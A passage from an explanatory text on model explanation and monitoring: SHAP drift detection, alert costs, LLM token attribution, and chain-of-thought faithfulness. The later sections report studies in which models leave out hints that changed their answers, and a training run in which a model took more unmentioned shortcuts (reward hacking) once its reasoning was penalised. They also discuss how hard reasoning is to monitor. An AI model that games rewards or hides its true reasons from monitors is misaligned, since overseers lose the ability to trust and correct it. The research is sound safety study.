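In the middle row, the model is always wrong but the attributions haven't changed. Simple input monitoring would immediately detect the change in b. In the bottom row, the attribution has doubled but the model is still always right, so an alert would be a false alarm. Even this false alarm depends on the baseline. If SHAP compares applicants with the training average instead of with a = 0, the average attribution size is 0.5 in all three rows.

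Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose a more sensitive way to compare attributions. They compute SHAP values for a held-out set of old cases and for the new cases, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it does no better than chance, they conclude that the model is behaving as before. If it does better, its weights show which features' attributions have changed. They compared this detector with others on artificial data:

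| What the detector examines | Notices when two features become correlated | Ignores a change in an unused feature | Identifies the features responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | No | No | No |
| All inputs together | Yes | No | No |
| Predictions | Yes | Yes | No |
| SHAP values | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence for the first column comes from an earlier version of *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), which used a model trained to predict the product of two features. The features were independent in the training data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Separate tests of the two inputs found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests of their SHAP values did (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). With 50,000 cases in each sample, a p-value that small doesn't mean the change was large. The result also depends on the two features interacting in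 the model. Taly and Sato point out that in a linear model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature, so attribution monitoring can miss a new correlation.

A sensitive detector can raise alerts about harmless changes. In another of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the outcome is the sum of two features. One ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and in the new data they swap ranges. The distribution of predictions doesn't change, so a detector that monitors predictions misses the swap, while the SHAP values clearly change. Mougan and colleagues count this as a success for SHAP. But a linear model that has learned to add the two features is still exactly right, so an engineer who investigated the alert would find nothing to fix.

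They also tested the detector on American census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data. The attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This ordering is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model became less accurate where the attributions changed most.

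The 2022 version claimed that changes in explanations could be a better indicator of falling accuracy than changes in inputs or predictions. One test concerned concept shift, where the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome changes, as when a recession makes the same applicants more likely to default. To show that SHAP values reveal concept shift, the researchers trained a second model on the new outcomes and compared its explanations with those of the first. A bank can't do that until it has the outcomes. The 2023 version states that the detector can't recognise concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy.

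Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, object that nobody has established when attribution monitoring reliably signals a loss of performance. They also criticise the assumption that performance will fall whenever an important feature drifts, because the model may handle the change well. For example, if applicants' incomes rise but the model was trained on many high earners, its predictions may be as good as before.

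Their alternative explains the estimated change in performance instead of the prediction. It matches each new case with the old case it most resembles, then replaces some of the new case's feature values with the old case's and estimates how performance would change. Shapley values divide the total change among the features. For the bank, this would distinguish a harmless drift in income from a harmful drift in utilisation. In Decker and colleagues' experiments with images, audio and tabular data, the method did better than several other methods. It still has to estimate performance without outcomes, which they acknowledge is impossible without assumptions about how the data have changed.

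### Stable attributions while performance falls

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, looked for cases where attributions stay the same as a model's performance deteriorates. They trained tree-based models on five datasets, added random noise to the test data, and checked whether SHAP still ranked the same features highest. Three of their random-forest results show how much the answer varies. AUC, the measure of ranking ability from the X-ray studies, is given here as a percentage.

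| Data | AUC before | AUC after | Top five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending, Gaussian noise | 87.0 | 87.0 | Same order |
| Artificial data, Gaussian noise | 94.7 | 84.6 | Same order |
| Crime in communities, stronger noise | 90.2 | 81.1 | Only one kept its place |

SHAP failed most clearly on the artificial data, where the model lost ten points while its top five features stayed in the same order. A ranking-based score such as NDCG would probably have stayed close to 1. In the crime data, by contrast, the attributions changed a great deal as performance fell. Zafar and colleagues also count the household data as a case that SHAP missed, because the inputs had changed. But the model's performance hadn't, so an engineer might well prefer not to get an alert.

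Zafar and colleagues' most worrying result concerns the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The false positive rate here is the share of people who didn't reoffend but whom the model labelled as likely to. When they added noise to age and race, this rate rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the group they call protected, and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the other group. Age wasn't among SHAP's top five features before or after. They conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP charts would miss the harm.

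That is true, but a much simpler check would have found it. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group, so the model must also have identified many more of the people who did reoffend. It was therefore labelling far more people as likely to reoffend, and a weekly count of its predictions would have shown this. The bank should count its refusals each week, in total and for each group, before paying for anything more elaborate.

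Zafar and colleagues recommend combining four signals: SHAP rankings, a decision tree fitted to imitate the whole model, a detector for drift in the inputs, and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence. Their framework calls for an audit if any of these changes enough. It did so in all 22 of their tests, but every test used drifted data. As they acknowledge, the results therefore don't show how often the framework would call for an audit when nothing was wrong.

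### False alarms and cost

Combining checks in this way multiplies false alarms. Suppose the bank runs four independent checks every day, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

If one day in a hundred has a real fault and the checks always catch it, 1,000 days will produce 10 real alarms and about 184 false ones. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms in a row are likely to stop looking carefully.

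Small samples make this worse. Nigenda and colleagues tested a bias alarm by running it 100 times on random samples from an income dataset. With about 2,000 records, it was almost always right. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when there was no bias, so up to a fifth of those runs could have been false alarms. They still chose 200 as the default. They also chose to estimate random variation from five resamples of the data, the only setting that remained unreliable with larger samples when there was no bias.

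The thresholds matter as much as the method. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes two ready-made monitoring programs that customers can adapt. By default, one raises an alert when more than 30% of the features have drifted, and the other when more than 5% have. For a model with 30 features, at least ten must drift to trigger the first alert and at least two to trigger the second. The same guide suggests an alert by default when accuracy falls below 80%. If only 4% of the bank's borrowers default, a model that predicts nobody will default is 96% accurate and would not trigger that alert.

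Explanations are also among the slower checks. In Hossain and colleagues' pipeline, the SHAP step took 125 seconds, compared with 41 for the fairness audit and 33 for drift detection. (Elsewhere they give 125 milliseconds for SHAP on 300 cases, so one of the figures may be in the wrong unit.) The time depends heavily on the type of model, and on their biggest dataset, explaining a random forest took over 30 times as long as explaining boosted trees. A bank can save computing time by explaining a random sample of applications once a day, but a smaller sample makes the attributions noisier and false alarms more likely.

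### What an alert should lead to

An attribution alert is a debugging signal, so the direct tests from the previous section apply. Google Cloud lists the usual causes of a change in importance: a new data source, a change in how software records the data, a different mix of users, or an update to another model that supplies a feature. The engineer can start by checking the data sources of the features whose attributions changed most. The engineer can also rerun recent applications with the suspect feature set to typical earlier values and count how many decisions change. The problem is less urgent if hardly any do.

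| What the engineer finds | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| A broken data feed | Repair it, and review the decisions made in the meantime |
| Many applicants unlike those in the training data | Send those applications to staff, and test the model on the most similar past loans |
| More missed payments than the model predicted | Recalibrate or retrain the model, and consider using the previous version until then |
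| No effect on decisions or early outcomes | Record the alert, and consider updating the baseline |

Missed payments in the first few months are useful because they are known long before the one-year outcome. They are an imperfect guide to default, but unlike attributions, they are evidence of whether the predictions were right.

Retraining shouldn't be the automatic response. Decker and colleagues point out that it doesn't help when a sensor is broken. With a credit model, the bank also won't know for a year whether this month's applicants will repay, so a pipeline that retrains as soon as the inputs drift would learn from almost the same loans as before. Retraining worked in Google's case because other features could replace F1, and presumably because a recommendation service finds out within hours what people click on.

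Nigenda and colleagues compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining only when recent errors became too large. In a simulation, the second policy gave smaller errors for the same number of retrainings. But it required knowing the error on the latest 100 cases, and a lender doesn't know that error.

When the bank retrains, the new model has to go through every check again, from the data to the release tests. Comparing its attributions with the old model's is useful at this point. At Google, the comparison showed which features had replaced F1. In a credit model, it might show that postcode had replaced a missing income field, which the bank would want to know before release.

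### Amazon's withdrawal

Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon doesn't plan to add features. Amazon closed SageMaker Clarify, the tool that computed the attributions, on the same date, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*.

Amazon now directs customers to a set of open-source programs as a replacement. It states in its guide that they support monitoring for attribution drift, but gives instructions only for replacing the checks on data quality, model quality and bias. It lists seven ready-made programs and doesn't describe any of them as monitoring attributions, so a bank that wants this check may have to build it.

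Amazon hasn't given a reason beyond "careful consideration", and it closed the whole service, including the checks on missing values and accuracy that every lender needs, so the closure isn't evidence that attribution monitoring failed. Still, a bank that has to rebuild its monitoring should probably begin with those checks and a way to match each prediction to its eventual outcome. It could then run attribution monitoring alongside them for a few months and count the faults it finds that the other checks miss.

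## Explanations of large language models

Suppose the bank also uses a large language model to read the letters people send with their applications. One applicant writes, "I have worked at the same hospital for six years. I missed two card payments in March." The model outputs, "High risk. The applicant missed two payments."

This letter has no columns, such as income or branch, for an explainer to score, and the output is text instead of a single number. The model's reply also includes its own explanation, in the second sentence. There is seldom a readable model that could do the same job, so the dispute here is mostly about which imperfect explanation to use and how far to rely on it.

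### Scoring the words behind an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on the tokens it has generated so far. The probability of a whole reply y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is

P(reply) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Token attribution scores each earlier token by how much it contributed to the model's output, but the user first has to choose which part of the output to explain. If the model gives a rating of "High", for example, a method might compare the probability of that word with and without an earlier sentence about card payments. If removing the sentence lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.3, the sentence mattered to the rating.

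To explain the word "payments" at the end of the reply, the method would probably highlight "payments" in the letter, because the model copied it from there. That shows where the word came from, but it doesn't show that the missed payments led to the rating. The word "risk" depends mostly on "High", which isn't in the letter.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) explains a whole reply by scoring each generated token against every earlier token in the prompt and the reply. It then averages the scores between each pair of sentences. Sentence scores are easier to read, but averaging can hide a decisive word. If "not" scores 0.6 in a 20-token sentence and the other tokens score 0, the sentence averages 0.03 and ranks below a four-token sentence whose tokens each score 0.05. Deletion-based methods can avoid this by deleting a whole sentence at a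 time.

### Missing words

LIME and SHAP both rely on the model's output when part of the input is missing. Deleting words from text often leaves something nobody would write. "I missed two card payments in March" might become "I two payments in". The model learned from ordinary writing, so its response to this fragment may have little to do with how it processed the full sentence. A drop in the probability of "High" could mean the missing words mattered, or only that the input no longer made sense.

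Researchers have tried gentler alternatives to deleting words. Some set the list of numbers that represents a token to zero, with a probability that depends on the token's score. ReAGent instead uses a second language model to suggest replacement words, which takes more computing. Huang and Chan (2026) use the zeroing approach in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* and acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

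An engineer who suspects a specific fault can avoid the problem by editing the text. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hiring model whose explanation highlights "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club". The engineer can change the line to "Member of Chess Club", which still reads naturally, and see whether the recommendation changes.

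Deleting text has another drawback, because a language model may already know what the deleted text said. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests explanations of generated biographies by calculating

gap = S − C

S measures how well the model's new text supports the original sentence when the model is given only the source sentences that the explanation identified. C measures the same thing when those source sentences are removed. A large gap between S and C suggests that the explanation identified the right sources. But the gap can be small even when the explanation is correct, because the model may not need the source. For example, a model could write from memory that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, so C would stay high with the source removed.

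The results also depend on the similarity measure used to compare the two texts. As expected, LIME and a simple search for matching words did better when the measure rewarded shared words.

### Stability, cost and usefulness

Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods with random scores on two language models, Llama and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They tested faithfulness in the two common ways, by keeping the high-scoring words and by removing them.

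They first found a flaw in an existing version of these tests. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, so the output changes less whether or not the scores are good. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132 on the first test, better than the 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, which kept about 18.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share of the words:

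(s₁^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

Here m is the number of words and π is the share to keep. Scores of 0.81 and 0.09, for example, would keep 45% of the words on average. To keep 60%, the test uses α = 0.5, which changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.3.

After this correction, every method beat random scores on the first test when results were averaged over five datasets, but none was clearly best. On the removal test, three of the eight methods did worse than random on one model, and two did worse on the other. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average on this test for both models.

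Most methods showed an advantage only when π was above one half. This is discouraging because people usually read these explanations as a short list of important words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task.

Explaining one text took from about 0.3 to 48 seconds, depending on the method, so explaining 50 letters would take from about 15 seconds to 40 minutes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that works directly with the probabilities in the formula for a reply and has no settings to choose. The paper acknowledges that other methods are faster and suggests using its method to choose their settings.

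*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* found that Integrated Gradients gave similar scores for similar sentences, while SHAP's scores varied with the background data and input format. Attention rollout, which combines the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, was the fastest of the three methods but often highlighted punctuation and other structural tokens. Despite its title, the study tested a small model that labels sentences as positive or negative, so it provides little evidence about long generated answers. It also judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words seemed plausible, which favours explanations that match people's expectations.

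None of these comparisons measured whether people given explanations found more faults in a model than people without them. Measuring this would require the kind of experiment Hullman, Guo and Ustun propose, with a stated task and a comparison group.

### The model's own account

A language model can also give a local explanation by describing its reasons in words. What this explanation can establish depends partly on when the model writes it.

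If the bank asks "Why?" after the model has replied "High risk", the model generates text that is likely to follow that question. The same network produces both the rating and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever led to the rating, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it does. Madsen and colleagues point out that developers train models on the judgements of people who can't see how the model works either. Such training rewards explanations that those people find convincing, whether or not they are true.

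Many recent models instead write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model generates each token of the answer from everything before it. Researchers can test whether it does by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. When Lanham and colleagues did so with Claude models, the effect on the answers varied a great deal between tasks.

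Even reasoning that affects the answer may omit other influences on it. The model still has access to the whole prompt when it answers, so a detail in the applicant's letter can influence the rating without appearing in the reasoning.

### Hints that changed the answer

To measure how often a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

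Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the design to 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, say, C. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened in 10,276 cases across the five kinds of hint that used added text. (The sixth only reordered the options.)

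A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The rate wasn't consistently higher for bigger models.

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young shows how much these figures depend on the judge. The alternative below counts any reasoning that contains telltale phrases and sends the rest to a panel of three other language models.

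| Source of the hint | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

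The judges' results differ most in cases involving an expert's opinion. A model might write "The professor says C, but let me work it out" and then reach C by its own argument. The phrase search counts this as disclosure, but Claude Sonnet 4 may not, because the model doesn't give the professor's view as its reason for the answer.

Which judge is better depends on the use. An engineer looking for a debugging signal needs only the mention, which is enough reason to try deleting the professor and running the question again. Someone owed the actual reason for a decision needs the stricter standard.

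The low figure for supposed earlier answers may partly reflect chance. Young compared each hinted answer with a single answer given without a hint, and some models would have switched to the suggested option after a change in the prompt's wording even without the hint. The hint about an earlier answer changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the hint about unauthorised access, so accidental switches could make up a larger share of its cases.

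DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, compared with the 39% Anthropic reported for it. The higher score doesn't show that the model had improved, because Young used more explicit hints and different judging criteria.

Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final replies separately. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their replies. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, so many replies may have been too short to mention anything else. Either way, a bank that saved only its model's replies would lose most of the evidence.

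### When training reaches the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

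Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, according to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning might conclude that the model was behaving better. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and 1,000 at the end, the number mentioned would fall from 888 to 636. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

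Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model, and by the end of the run the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts. It supports the limited lesson that a signal can become less useful when training rewards it for looking good. A bank would run a similar risk if it retrained a credit model until the branch disappeared from its SHAP charts.

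Training can also make reasoning more useful. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without rewarding it for looking harmless. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, and it improved all three. But reasoning can predict an answer perfectly and still omit its cause, as when it consists of "The answer is C" and doesn't mention the professor.

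OpenAI expects models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Better-trained base models did better on the first, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect.

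### Looking inside, with a task in mind

Mechanistic interpretability comes closest to transparency of all this research because it studies a model's internal computations directly. Two of its leading teams have recently moved away from trying to explain whole models.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team that had aimed to reverse-engineer networks now chooses specific safety problems and measures its progress on them by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

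One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The team therefore wants to monitor internal activity for misbehaviour that the text doesn't mention. It also investigates incidents to find out what led a model to act as it did.

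Both teams have in effect adopted the practical stance. By this standard, a tool that reads a model's internal activity succeeds if it catches shortcuts that someone reading the model's written reasoning would miss, even if most of the network remains unexplained. This is a choice about priorities and doesn't show that a large model can't be fully explained.

Madsen and colleagues argue for a more basic change because, in their view, neither post hoc explanations nor inherently interpretable models have worked well enough. Researchers keep proposing post hoc methods that others later show to be unfaithful. Supposedly interpretable neural networks often have only one readable part, such as attention weights, connected to parts that nobody can read.

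This criticism is fair for language models but weaker for lending, where small additive models can be both readable and accurate. Madsen and colleagues themselves accept choosing a linear regression for its readability, provided that someone also measures faithfulness.

They discuss three possible replacements:

| Approach | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to suit an explainer | Training rewards accurate predictions and faithful explanations together | An explainer trained alongside the model can learn to pass on the answer in disguise |
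| Make faithfulness easy to measure | Training includes inputs with words missing | Searching for the most faithful explanation is slow |
| Let the model explain itself | The model generates an answer and an account of it | No known way to make the account faithful |

The approach in the middle row deals directly with unnatural inputs. If a model often saw text with gaps during training, its response to a gap is better evidence of what the missing word contributed. Researchers have done this with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, without restricting the models' design. Those models are tiny by current standards, however, and a bank that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way. The bank can still rewrite the sentence about card payments so that it reads naturally, and run the letter again.
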